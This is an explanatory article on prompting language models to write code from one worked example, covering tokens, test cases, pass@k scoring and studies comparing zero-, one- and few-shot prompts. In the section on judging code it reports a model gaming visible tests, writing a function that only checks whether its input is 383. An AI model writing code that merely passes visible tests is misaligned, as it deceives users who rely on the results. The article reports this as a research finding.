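# Prompting a language model to write code from one worked example, and the limits for long programs

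## What a one-example prompt for code contains

In one-shot prompting, the user shows a language model one finished piece of work and asks for another of the same kind. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the text it receives is called the prompt. A one-shot prompt for code contains a worked example, which is a short description of a program followed by the program itself, and then a description of the new program the user wants. The user needs no training data and does not change the model. The term "one-shot" in this sense dates to OpenAI's 2020 paper presenting GPT-3. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside users, people were getting code from it by including a couple of solved tasks in the prompt.

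### Writing one token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, the units into which software splits text before the model processes it. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page for programmers, estimates that a token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. A token can also be a single character or a punctuation mark, and spaces affect the count. Spaces matter more in code than in prose because code is full of indentation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public Python code. Adding tokens that each represent a run of spaces reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30 percent.

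To write the next token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Earlier text therefore affects what the model writes next, even though the model itself stays the same. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) gives an example on his blog: GPT-3 usually completes "Mary had a" with "little lamb", but completes "In the hospital, Mary had a" with "baby" or "series of tests".

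A worked example changes which code a model is likely to write. Suppose a prompt holds only the opening line of a function called `parse_size`. The function might return a number or a piece of text, and it might come bare or inside three paragraphs of explanation. Now put above that line a description of some other function, then that function in full, then a description of `parse_size`. The text now has a pattern (description, bare function, description), and continuations that keep to the pattern become more probable than those that break it. *Parametric memory and context*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, separates two sources an answer can draw on, the model's weights and the context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has learned about Python. Only the context can supply the fact that this user wants a bare function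 that returns an integer.

The software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, rather than always picking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce a different program on every call, which matters when measuring how well a prompt works.

A raw model also doesn't reliably stop when its answer is complete. Chen and colleagues found that Codex would finish the function they wanted and then write more functions, so they cut the text off as soon as the model began a new class, function or comment, or an unindented `if` or `print` line. Today's chat models learn in later training to end their answers, but they still work by continuing the text they are given.

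The worked example, the request and the answer must all fit in the model's context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2's holds a million, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. A separate output limit caps the length of a single answer.

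### Where zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from

Before GPT-3, getting a model to do a new task usually meant fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on thousands of labelled cases. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could do new tasks from the prompt alone. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. A one-shot prompt adds one solved case of the task, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window. Brown and colleagues kept one-shot separate because it resembles the way people often receive a task. For example, someone hiring workers on an online platform commonly gives them one sample. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and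 71.2 percent few-shot.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the term "in-context learning" for a model's adapting to material in its prompt without any change to its weights. The adapting takes place in the temporary numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, for that prompt. The paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or only recognises a pattern it met in training, and uses the term for both. Gwern, an early user who wrote about GPT-3 at length that year, preferred the term "prompt programming".

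Brown and colleagues describe the prompt, including its demonstrations, as a form of task specification. For code, a narrower definition is more practical. The task specification is everything in the prompt that fixes what the new program must do: its description, its signature (the line with the function's name, inputs and type of result), its test cases and any constraints. The worked example is not part of the specification because it concerns a different program.

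OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically to write code, and the first people to make it do so were mostly playing. When OpenAI (2020) opened the model to selected users on June 11, it told them they could "program" it with just a few examples, with success depending on the complexity of the task. A month later Sharif Shameem posted a demonstration, reproduced on the site AIhub, of GPT-3 writing JSX, a notation for the layout of web pages. Shameem had written two samples, and GPT-3 formatted nearly all of the others properly. The exceptions included tables, whose code ran past a limit of 512 tokens, so length was a problem from the start. Within days, Jordan Singer gave GPT-3 two descriptions of phone apps, each paired with structured data from which a plugin for the design program Figma could draw the app, as he recounts in the newsletter I build my ideas (2020). The model then produced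 a description of its own, together with the data for it. This is expected of a system that continues patterns, since the likeliest text after two pairs is another pair.

### The prompt, part by part

In one small prompt, the task is to write a Python function that converts a written file size to bytes, and the worked example is a function that converts a written duration to seconds.

```
# Task: convert a duration such as "1h30m" to a whole number of seconds.
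# Test: parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400
def parse_duration(text: str) -> int:
    seconds = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    total, number = 0, ""
    for char in text:
        if char.isdigit():
            number += char
        else:
            total += int(number) * seconds[char]
            number = ""
    return total

# Task: convert a file size such as "2.5MB" to a whole number of bytes.
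# Test: parse_size("2.5MB") == 2500000
def parse_size(text: str) -> int:
```

| Text in the prompt | Belongs to | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| "convert a duration such as…" | worked example | describes the solved task |
| `parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400` | worked example | gives one result of the finished program |
| `def parse_duration` down to `return total` | worked example | the finished program |
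| "convert a file size such as…" | task specification | describes the new task |
| `parse_size("2.5MB") == 2500000` | task specification | test case: one result the new program must give |
| `def parse_size(text: str) -> int:` | task specification | signature: name, input and type of result |

The prompt ends after the signature of `parse_size`, and the model writes the function body. Removing everything above the second "Task" line would make the prompt zero-shot, while adding another solved task above that line would make it few-shot.

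The test case shows how many bytes are in a megabyte, which the description doesn't specify. Some programs count a megabyte as 1,000,000 bytes and others as 1,048,576. With the larger unit, "2.5MB" would be 2,621,440 bytes, so the expected result of 2500000 rules it out. The prompt still leaves other cases unspecified, such as what should happen with "2.5 mb" or an empty string.

The two tasks are similar, but their input formats differ. A duration is a series of whole numbers, each followed by a one-letter unit, while a file size is a single number, possibly with a decimal point, followed by a two-letter unit. A copy of the `parse_duration` program with only its table of units changed would crash at the decimal point in "2.5MB".

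For long programs, the request grows but the worked example stays the same. Instead of `parse_size` alone, the new task is a library for reading settings files, with 50 such functions that each convert one kind of written value into something a program can use.

### Worked examples and test cases

In that prompt, "example" might mean either the worked example, which is `parse_duration` with its description and program, or the test case, `parse_size("2.5MB") == 2500000`. The worked example shows what a solved task looks like but contains no information about file sizes. The test case gives one expected result of the function the user wants. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) describes test cases as partial executable specifications, which can define the order of results or the handling of boundary cases more exactly than a short description.

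Published studies use "few-shot" both for prompts that pair a task with a complete function and for prompts that give only inputs and outputs of the requested function, so a reader can easily confuse the two from a title alone. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) note that few-shot prompting for code would normally be the first kind. They judged it impractical for users and saw no obvious way to choose the tasks, so they gave the model two inputs of the requested function with their outputs, one typical and one an edge case. Their finding that "few-shot" prompting significantly improved correctness is therefore about test cases. They suspect that the pairs helped by conveying the types of the inputs and outputs, which a signature also does. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk,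 Oertel and Hebig (2026) repeated part of the study on three pairs of older and newer models and used "few-shot" in the same sense. Their finding that the newer GPT model gained little or nothing from such prompting is therefore not direct evidence about worked examples either.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) also use test cases as their examples in *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* One such test case is `incr_list([1,2,3]) == [2,3,4]`, for a function that adds one to every element of a list. They note in a footnote that this differs from in-context learning as usually understood. The model's task is to write a program from a description, but a test case pairs one list with another, so it is not an example of that task.

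Other work uses the words as Brown and colleagues did. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), few-shot prompting means placing other solved problems before the new one. Each problem also carries test cases, so the prompt contains both kinds of "example", and one sentence in the paper uses the word for both. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), few-shot means three pairs of a requirement and the code that implements it. The phrase "input/output example" can also refer to a worked example. In *Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the "input" is a problem statement with a flowchart and the "output" is its solution code. Because the terms are used in different ways, a reader has to look at the prompt itself to know what a study measured.

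### How researchers judge the code

Comparing a generated program word by word with a reference solution is a poor way to judge correctness, because many different programs do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on such a comparison than correct ones. Researchers therefore run the code on test cases and count it as correct only if it passes them all.

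Those tests should be left out of the prompt. A version of `parse_size` that ignores its input and always returns 2500000 passes the one visible test but would fail a hidden test such as `parse_size("10KB") == 10000`. Models do write such code, though rarely. Austin and colleagues asked their model for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23. Only one of the three tests in the prompt, the one for 383, had a positive answer, and the model wrote a function that checked whether the input was 383. A more common problem is that the visible tests are too easy. When the team wrote tougher tests for 50 tasks, 33 tasks had solutions that passed the original tests, and 29 had solutions that also passed the tougher ones.

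HumanEval is one of two benchmarks, or collections of tasks, that recur in this literature. Chen and colleagues published it with Codex. They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because the public code on which such models train already contains solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem has a signature, a description inside the function, a reference solution and tests, 7.7 on average.

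MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, consists of 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers. Each task has a description (usually one sentence), a reference solution and three tests. In the original experiments, the prompt includes the same three tests used to check the answer.

The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. With k = 1 it is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is the figure that matters to somebody who asks once and uses what comes back. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs for a task, count the c that pass, and compute

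pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program fails.

If a model writes five versions of `parse_size` and two of them pass, pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. For pass@2, the five programs make ten possible pairs, and both programs fail in three of those pairs, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula, here 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased and gives too low an estimate on average. They generated 200 programs per problem, for values of k up to 100, and averaged the estimates over all the problems.

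Results depend heavily on k, the number of programs a model may try for each problem. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2 percent with 100, while GPT-3 solved none. Austin and colleagues report a similar gap for prompts that show all three of a task's tests. Their largest model solved 58.4 percent of the MBPP test tasks at least once in 80 attempts, but only 16.8 percent of its programs passed. These figures are five years old and are a poor guide to what models can do now, but the gap is a reason to check k before comparing two results.

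A high pass@k is also of limited use to someone who has no tests to find a correct program among the k. Chen and colleagues tried choosing without tests, using a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. That version solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems when it generated one program for each, and 77.5 percent when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 programs passed. Choosing the program with the highest average token log-probability from the 100 solved 44.5 percent, a modest gain over generating one program.

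## Deciding whether to include a worked example

A worked example takes effort to write or find and makes the prompt longer, so it should raise the share of correct programs enough to justify both. In 2021 the improvement seemed easily large enough. Newer models gain little or nothing from worked examples when they write Python, and in one set of Java experiments the larger models gave fewer than half as many correct answers with worked examples as without them. The clearest recent gains come from a small model writing programming languages that are rare in training data.

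### The first measurements

Austin and colleagues measured the effect of worked examples on their largest model, which had 137 billion parameters. They put up to three solved problems before each of 500 MBPP test problems, generated 80 programs per problem and ran them all.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Problems solved by at least one program | Share of all programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
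| 0 | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

The first worked example added 12 percentage points to the share of problems solved (60 of 500 problems) and increased the share of correct programs by half. A second example added 3.8 points to the share of problems solved but did not change the share of correct programs. The difference between two and three examples is too small to be meaningful, since the team's best result was 59.6 percent in one run and 59.0 percent in another.

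The jump from none to one is less clean than it looks. In the zero-shot condition, the prompts supplied only the function's name. For the file-size task, that would mean giving the model `parse_size` with no description and no test case, and leaving it to guess that the answer should be a number of bytes. The prompts with worked examples also described the new problem and showed its three test cases. The 12 points therefore mix the effect of a worked example with the effect of a specification, and the published figures give no way to separate the two. (That a model could solve 43.2 percent of the problems from names is less strange than it sounds. It had 80 attempts at each, and the problems included some like merge sort, where the name says nearly everything.)

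A worked example was also more useful in 2021. The model's training data included Python only where code appeared on web pages, such as question-and-answer sites, and the model had no further training in following instructions. Given only a request, such a model may well continue with another question or a stray comment, because web pages often do. Putting a solved problem above the request makes that less likely.

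Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, used a fairer baseline, since even their zero-shot prompt contained the library imports, the function's signature and a description of the task. Their benchmark, ODEX, consists of programming questions from Stack Overflow, and about half of the 439 English ones need a software library. They tested three versions of Codex, whose zero-shot pass@1 on the English questions was 31.9, 33.6 and 47.2 percent, and then added descriptions of one, two or three other tasks, each with its code, ahead of the task. These worked examples clearly helped the two weaker versions but barely helped the strongest.

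Since nothing else in the prompt changed, this comparison is better evidence than the MBPP table that the worked examples themselves raised correctness. It is also an early sign that the benefit shrinks as models improve, though it covers only three versions of one model family.

### Models that follow instructions

Today's chat models have had further training on requests paired with good answers, so a plain request for a function usually gets a function without a worked example. The example's remaining effects can be harmful, as Zaiyu Cheng and Antonio Mastropaolo found in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*. They tested five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), ranging from a bare statement of the job to a list of four rules. They combined each with zero-shot prompts and with two kinds of three-shot prompt.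 One kind used the same three examples for every task. For the other, software searched 100,000 solved tasks per language and picked the three most similar to the new one.

The tasks were 230 Java functions and 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark built from real open-source projects. Three of the models were the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family specialised in code. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, is a general model from OpenAI. The table shows pass@1 in percent with the shortest system prompt and the temperature set to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token.

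| Model | Java, zero-shot | Java, fixed three | Java, retrieved three | Python, zero-shot | Python, fixed three | Python, retrieved three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 32.6 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 37.4 | 7.0 | 17.8 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6 | 14.4 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 20.9 |

In Python, worked examples changed scores by at most 1.7 points, or four tasks, compared with zero-shot. In Java, they lowered every score, and fixed examples severely hurt the larger models. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model went from 86 correct functions to 16, far fewer than the smallest model in its family. Retrieved examples recovered part of the loss for that model and for GPT-OSS-20B, but not for the two smaller models.

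Some of the damage from fixed worked examples seems to concern the form of the answer more than the ability to program. Adding one rule to the system prompt, to keep strictly to the requested signature and types, raised the 7-billion-weight model's score with these examples from 13.0 to 24.8 percent and the 32-billion-weight model's from 7.0 to 17.0 percent. With GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 1, so that its answers varied, the examples cut Java pass@1 from 37.8 to 18.3 percent but pass@5 only from 48.7 to 45.7 percent. This suggests that the model could still write most of the functions it could write without the examples, but did so less often.

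Retrieved worked examples beat zero-shot prompting in one notable case. GPT-OSS-20B solved 44.8 percent of the Java tasks with retrieved examples, the longest system prompt and a temperature of 1, while its best zero-shot score was 42.6 percent. Cheng and Mastropaolo take this as evidence that well-matched worked examples help when combined with strict instructions. I would not base a prompt on this result, because the difference is five tasks out of 230 and their significance tests, which compare system prompts, don't test whether adding worked examples helps.

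Another possible remedy is to explain the worked examples. *CL4SE* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering tasks, compares code-generation prompts with and without reasoning in their examples. Adding the reasoning raised pass@1 for every model, by 3 to 5.72 percent for code-specialised models and models with low zero-shot scores. Examples without reasoning gave strong models little guidance and could act as noise. These results do not by themselves show that explained examples work better than no examples, so this advice is better suited to someone who has already decided to include one.

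Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, gave six models 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages and generated five programs for each. They compared a standard prompt with a "1-shot" prompt, which added one input to the requested program and its output. Averaged over the models, pass@1 changed by no more than 0.01 in any language. The added pair is a test case, so the result is not direct evidence about worked examples. However, their explanation also applies to worked examples. The standard prompt already described the input and output formats in detail, so the pair contained little new information. A worked example that only repeats what is in the prompt, or what the model has learned in training, should be about as useless.

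### Models that reason first

Reasoning models, which use tokens to work through a problem before writing an answer, might need worked examples even less. The limited evidence suggests this, but little of it concerns worked examples for code.

Rudyk and colleagues summarise a comparison by another group, also led by an author named Wang, of GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini on writing, translating and repairing code. GPT-4o still gained from structured prompts, while o1-mini often did as well or better with a simple zero-shot instruction. The reasoning model's advantage was 16.67 percent on problems that took more than five steps of reasoning and 2.89 percent on simpler ones. This fits the idea that a reasoning model already does what elaborate prompts were used to achieve. But "structured prompts" is a broad category, and the summary does not report results for worked examples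 separately.

The most direct test of worked examples is in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compares prompts that include solved problems, with their reasoning, to prompts that only ask the model to reason. It uses GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and another benchmark called MATH. The solved problems did not improve the results of recent strong models, even when the researchers used enhanced versions of them. They mainly helped the model give its answer in the expected format, although weaker models may still benefit more broadly. The researchers also found that common scoring software for GSM8K gave scores that were too low when the prompt had no solved problems, so some of the advantage previously seen for solved problems on that benchmark was probably a scoring error.

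Extra text can also change how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, on 1,055 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Each task appeared either alone or with additional text, such as earlier turns of a conversation. Both models reasoned much less with the additional text. In the conversation setting, Qwen3.5-27B wrote nearly 3.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. When gpt-oss-120b had to solve two tasks in one answer, its accuracy also dropped noticeably.

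That experiment didn't include a worked example, which is at least somewhat relevant to the task. But a worked example is still extra text, and it may shorten the reasoning in the same way. Whether that would matter probably depends on the task. A function like `parse_size` needs little reasoning, whereas a hard algorithmic problem may need all the reasoning the model would otherwise have done.

All the models in these experiments are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The trend across model generations suggests that a worked example will do little to make the newest models' answers more correct on ordinary tasks, but this is an extrapolation.

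### Rare languages and unfamiliar formats

A worked example is most worth including when the model has seen little of the kind of code it has to write. Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Code*, studied Prolog and Lisp. Prolog is unusual in that a program states facts and rules, and the software that runs it searches for an answer. The researchers report that language models writing Prolog use built-in operations that do not exist and write it as though it were an ordinary step-by-step language.

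In one study, models solved GSM8K word problems by writing a program whose result was the answer, with four attempts at each problem. Before any training by the researchers, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 63.7 percent in Prolog with no worked example and 81.4 percent with one. In Lisp, its score rose from 57.2 to 81.1 percent. The gain in Prolog was larger on harder variants of such problems. With one clause added to each question, the score rose from 46.9 to 75.4 percent, and with two it rose from 29.8 to 58.8 percent.

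These are big effects for a single worked example. Llama 3.3, a general model ten times as large, solved 83.9 percent of the original problems in Prolog without an example, and a short piece of correct code brought the small model to within three percentage points of that score.

The team then trained the small model further, using the results of running its programs as feedback. After the most successful version of this training, the best Prolog scores were 88.2 percent zero-shot and 89.3 percent one-shot, and the best Lisp scores were 87.6 and 87.3 percent. The worked example no longer made much difference, which suggests that it had been making up for the model's unfamiliarity with the languages.

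Two features of the experiment probably inflate the measured benefit of the worked example. The model had to put its reasoning, code and final query into separate tagged parts, and a worked example can show that layout as well as the language. The tasks were also all arithmetic word problems, so one solved problem resembles every new one. In the team's smaller trial on 20 varied Prolog tasks, including quicksort and the Towers of Hanoi, the 7-billion-parameter model still did better after training with one example in the prompt than with none. But with only 20 tasks, a different result on one task changes the score by five percentage points.

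Rust is much less common than Python in public code. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, 42 percent of the Rust programs written by the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model failed to compile, compared with 1 percent of its Python programs. Adding a test case made no difference to Rust scores. This would be expected if the trouble was the language, because a test case made of an input and an output contains no Rust. A solved task in Rust would contain some, but the team did not try one.

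The value of an example is harder to judge for unfamiliar formats, because the one relevant study lacks a baseline. *LLM4VV* (Sollenberger, Ali Zada and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on writing tests for compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. The tests covered OpenMP and OpenACC, annotations that let C, C++ or Fortran code run on many processors at once. The prompts contained several sample tests, one sample test, detailed instructions, or passages automatically retrieved from the official specifications. Several samples gave the best results on average, with detailed instructions a close second.

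No prompt in that study made a plain request, so the results cannot show how much one sample helps compared with none. The one-sample prompt also described features of OpenMP and OpenACC, which makes it harder to compare even with the prompts that had several samples. A generated test counted as a pass if it compiled and ran without an error, whether or not it tested anything properly. Written instructions did almost as well as samples. The choice of model made a far larger difference, with pass rates across all the prompts ranging from 1.7 percent for the worst model to 43.4 percent for the best.

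A company's private library or in-house file format is unlikely to appear in a public model's training data, which makes it a little like a rare language. A worked example that uses the library should then help for the same reason that the solved problem in Prolog did. This is a plausible guess that none of these experiments tests.

### A trial with and without the worked example

Very few studies compare one worked example with none while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The ODEX and Prolog experiments do, but on models that are now old or small. Someone deciding whether to include `parse_duration` in a prompt for a current model will learn more from testing it on their own tasks than from these studies.

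For the settings-file library, the tasks would be functions like those it needs, such as ones that read sizes, dates and colours. Each task needs a description, a signature and some tests that never appear in the prompt. The user sends each task to the same model twice, with the same settings, once with the worked example and once without. The rest of the prompt must be identical, including any test case that belongs to the specification, or the trial will have the same flaw as the zero row in the MBPP table.

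If the worked example is there mainly to get a bare function with no explanation around it, the zero-shot prompt it is compared with should ask for a bare function in words. Otherwise the trial compares a clear request with a vague one. The software that extracts the code from the answers also needs checking. Cheng and Mastropaolo noticed that some answers had stray text before the code, such as the name of the language, which could make a correct program fail, so they removed it before running the tests. A zero-shot prompt may well produce more of this stray text, and would then look worse than it is.

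Suppose a user runs 200 tasks and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| | Passes with the worked example | Fails with the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without it** | 110 | 10 |
| **Fails without it** | 18 | 62 |

The model solves 120 tasks (60 percent) with the zero-shot prompt and 128 (64 percent) with the one-shot prompt. This gain of four percentage points is not enough on its own to justify keeping the worked example.

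Both prompts gave the same result on 172 of the tasks, so only the other 28 can show which prompt is better. The worked example fixed 18 of these and broke 10. If it made no difference, each of the 28 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the chance of 18 or more fixes would be about 0.092. An equally uneven split in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the usual practice is to double this probability, which gives p ≈ 0.185. A worked example with no effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven in almost one trial out of five.

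This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Cheng and Mastropaolo used to compare their system prompts. It makes better use of the data than a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated groups. Such a test gives a p-value of about 0.41 for 120 out of 200 against 128 out of 200, because it ignores that the tasks were the same.

With 28 changed tasks, p would fall below the customary 0.05 only if at least 20 were fixed and at most 8 broken, a gain of six points. A larger trial can detect smaller gains. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, 36 fixed and 20 broken, p would be about 0.044. The 200-task trial was too small to tell a four-point gain from luck, so its result does not show that the worked example is useless.

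Luck also plays a part because some tasks would switch between passing and failing even if the user sent the same prompt twice. Running the zero-shot prompt a second time shows how many. If 25 tasks change between two identical runs, most of the 28 changes in the trial probably have nothing to do with the worked example. Several attempts per task give a steadier picture, but the user should still count tasks, for instance by treating a task as solved if at least three of five programs pass. Entering five attempts at each of 200 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks would make the p-value misleadingly small.

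Trying several worked examples is worthwhile because one can do much better than another, but it also raises the chance of a false positive. If a user tests five useless examples and accepts any result with p below 0.05, the chance that at least one appears to help is about 23 percent, assuming independent results. Cheng and Mastropaolo used Holm's correction for their many comparisons. With five candidates, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.01, the next smallest to be below 0.0125, and so on up to 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

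A simpler method is to split the tasks in half, pick the best candidate on one half, and compare it with the zero-shot prompt on the other. The winning candidate's score on the first half will usually be somewhat too high, because it won partly by luck.

Finally, the user should read the programs for the 10 tasks that the worked example broke. If they have the wrong function name or return the wrong type, one more line of instruction may fix them, as the rule about signatures fixed part of the Java results. If the logic is wrong, the worked example may be a poor match for the tasks.

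## Writing the specification that goes with the example

Both prompts in the trial above share one specification, and for current models its wording usually matters more than the worked example. In its vaguest usable form, the file-size request would be:

```
# Convert a file size to bytes.
def parse_size(text):
```

This leaves open everything that the prompt in the first section did and, without its test case, the size of a megabyte too. A human programmer would probably ask. A model usually just writes a function, and the function settles each question one way or another. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, call this assumption injection. A precise version settles the questions beforehand:

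```
# Task: convert a file size such as "2.5MB" to a whole number of bytes.
# The input is a decimal number, then optional spaces, then B, KB, MB or GB
# in upper or lower case. Each unit is 1000 times the one before it.
# Use exact decimal arithmetic and drop any leftover fraction of a byte.
# Raise ValueError for any other input, including an empty string,
# a negative number or a missing unit. Use only the standard library.
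# Test: parse_size("2.5MB") == 2500000
# Test: parse_size("1.005 kb") == 1005
def parse_size(text: str) -> int:
```

### The description

An early experiment with the MBPP benchmark measured the effect of clearer problem descriptions. Some of the benchmark's crowdworkers had written ambiguous problems, such as one asking for "the number of squares in a rectangle", so Austin and colleagues edited part of the collection by hand. They compared the two versions on 100 problems. Their largest model solved 63 of the original problems and 79 of the edited ones, and the share of its programs that were correct rose from 20.8 to 31.9 percent. Two smaller models solved 10 and 13 more of the edited problems than of the originals.

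The team had changed the text of 56 problems and the test cases of 30, with some overlap. They read 38 problems whose results differed between the two versions. In 15 of these, only the text had changed. Eleven of the 15 edits added detail, such as that the function should flatten a list before summing it. Four added information about the signature, such as that the function should return a list of lists, and two removed a requirement. In another seven problems, only the test cases had changed, sometimes because the old ones required exact equality between decimal numbers, which can fail a correct program.

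Nine of the 38 had no edits, so their results changed only by chance. Chance also explains about two of the 16 extra problems the largest model solved. The other 14 or so are still a large gain from adding a few words and repairing tests.

The same model tended to fail when a problem resembled a more common one. When the prompt asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, the model wrote code that returned the largest digit. A description should therefore state what makes the task unusual. For `parse_size`, that is probably the size of the units.

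The amount of detail a specification needs depends on the task. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, had GPT-4.1 write a very detailed description of each of 284 problems from the original prompt and the reference solution. They then shortened the descriptions to various lengths and tested eight models on them. Given only the signature and any necessary imports, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 28.0 percent of the HumanEval problems. It solved 79.9 percent with descriptions of up to 50 words, 86.0 percent with up to 100 and 92.1 percent with up to 200, but only 86.0 percent with the full descriptions. HumanEval's own prompts gave about the same score as the full descriptions. On these easy problems, most of the improvement came from the first hundred words.

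On harder problems, accuracy kept rising as the prompts became more detailed. On 60 tasks in scientific computing that called for OpenMP, the same model solved 66.7 percent with the benchmark's own prompts, 80.0 percent with 200-word summaries and 96.7 percent with the full descriptions. The last figure is inflated, because Zi and colleagues rewrote 19 of the 60 full descriptions until the same model could solve the problems reliably. The descriptions also came from a finished solution, which someone asking for new code doesn't have. Even so, the model evidently could write most of these programs when told exactly what to write.

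The most useful details in that study were the form of the inputs and outputs, the handling of edge cases, and a breakdown into steps. *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern in prompts that a model had rewritten after its earlier programs failed. Of the successful rewrites, 57 percent added detail about the method to use, 44 percent clarified the input and output format, and 12 percent named the errors the program should raise. How often each kind of detail was added is only a rough guide to how much it helped.

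### The signature

The signature takes the least effort to write of any part of a specification, and it was the most effective part in the one large experiment that isolates its effect. Khojah and colleagues took 221 Python functions from real projects and wrote 32 prompts for each, covering every combination of five additions to a plain description: the signature, two input-output pairs, a list of available packages, an instruction to think step by step, and a role ("a software developer who follows best coding practices"). They ran every prompt three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model.

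GPT-4o's pass@1 was 47.5 percent with the plain description. The best combination, the signature and the two pairs, raised it to 57.5 percent, and using all five additions gave a lower score than that. Adding only the instruction to think step by step gave the worst result, 47.1 percent. The package list, the step-by-step instruction and the role had no significant effect on correctness for any of the three models.

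The errors suggest that a signature helps by showing the model how other code will call the function. Without a signature, programs more often crashed because they took the wrong number or order of inputs, or tried to import something that did not exist. When the prompt included one, most of the failing programs ran but returned a wrong answer, so the rest of the specification still has to describe the logic. Getting the function's name right cannot explain the benefit, because the researchers renamed every generated function before testing it.

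A version of `parse_size` that returns a decimal number would still pass the test cases, because Python treats 2500000.0 and 2500000 as equal. Only the words "whole number" and the `-> int` in the signature specify an integer.

Listing packages helps less. Khojah and colleagues examined five prompts that had named a package but still led to import errors, and found that the model had invented functions for packages it did not know. Pasting in the signatures of the functions the model should use would work better for a private library, though the experiment did not test this.

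### Test cases

Test cases are exact, but a model has to infer the rule behind them. In *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well models could write 172 C# functions from test cases alone. They named every function `Puzzle` so that the name gave no hint, and sent more test cases whenever a program passed the ones the model had seen but was still wrong. With five attempts at each function, GPT-4o-mini solved 26 percent from test cases alone. Adding a vague keyword such as "Arithmetic Operation" raised this to 45 percent, and adding a full description raised it to 88 percent.

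The extra test cases in later rounds helped little. About nine in ten of GPT-4o-mini's successes came in the first two rounds, and most of the other models barely improved after the first. The researchers advise putting the most representative test cases in the first prompt, and restarting with a new combined prompt if several rounds of corrections have failed. The models they tested are small by today's standards, but the advice takes no extra effort to follow.

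Once the prompt includes a description, one test case seems to provide most of the benefit. When Austin and colleagues showed their model all three of a problem's tests instead of one, it solved only three more problems out of 500. Wang and colleagues found that one randomly chosen test case clearly improved results on ODEX and that including all of them added little. However, ODEX has only 1.8 test cases per problem on average, so "all" often meant one or two.

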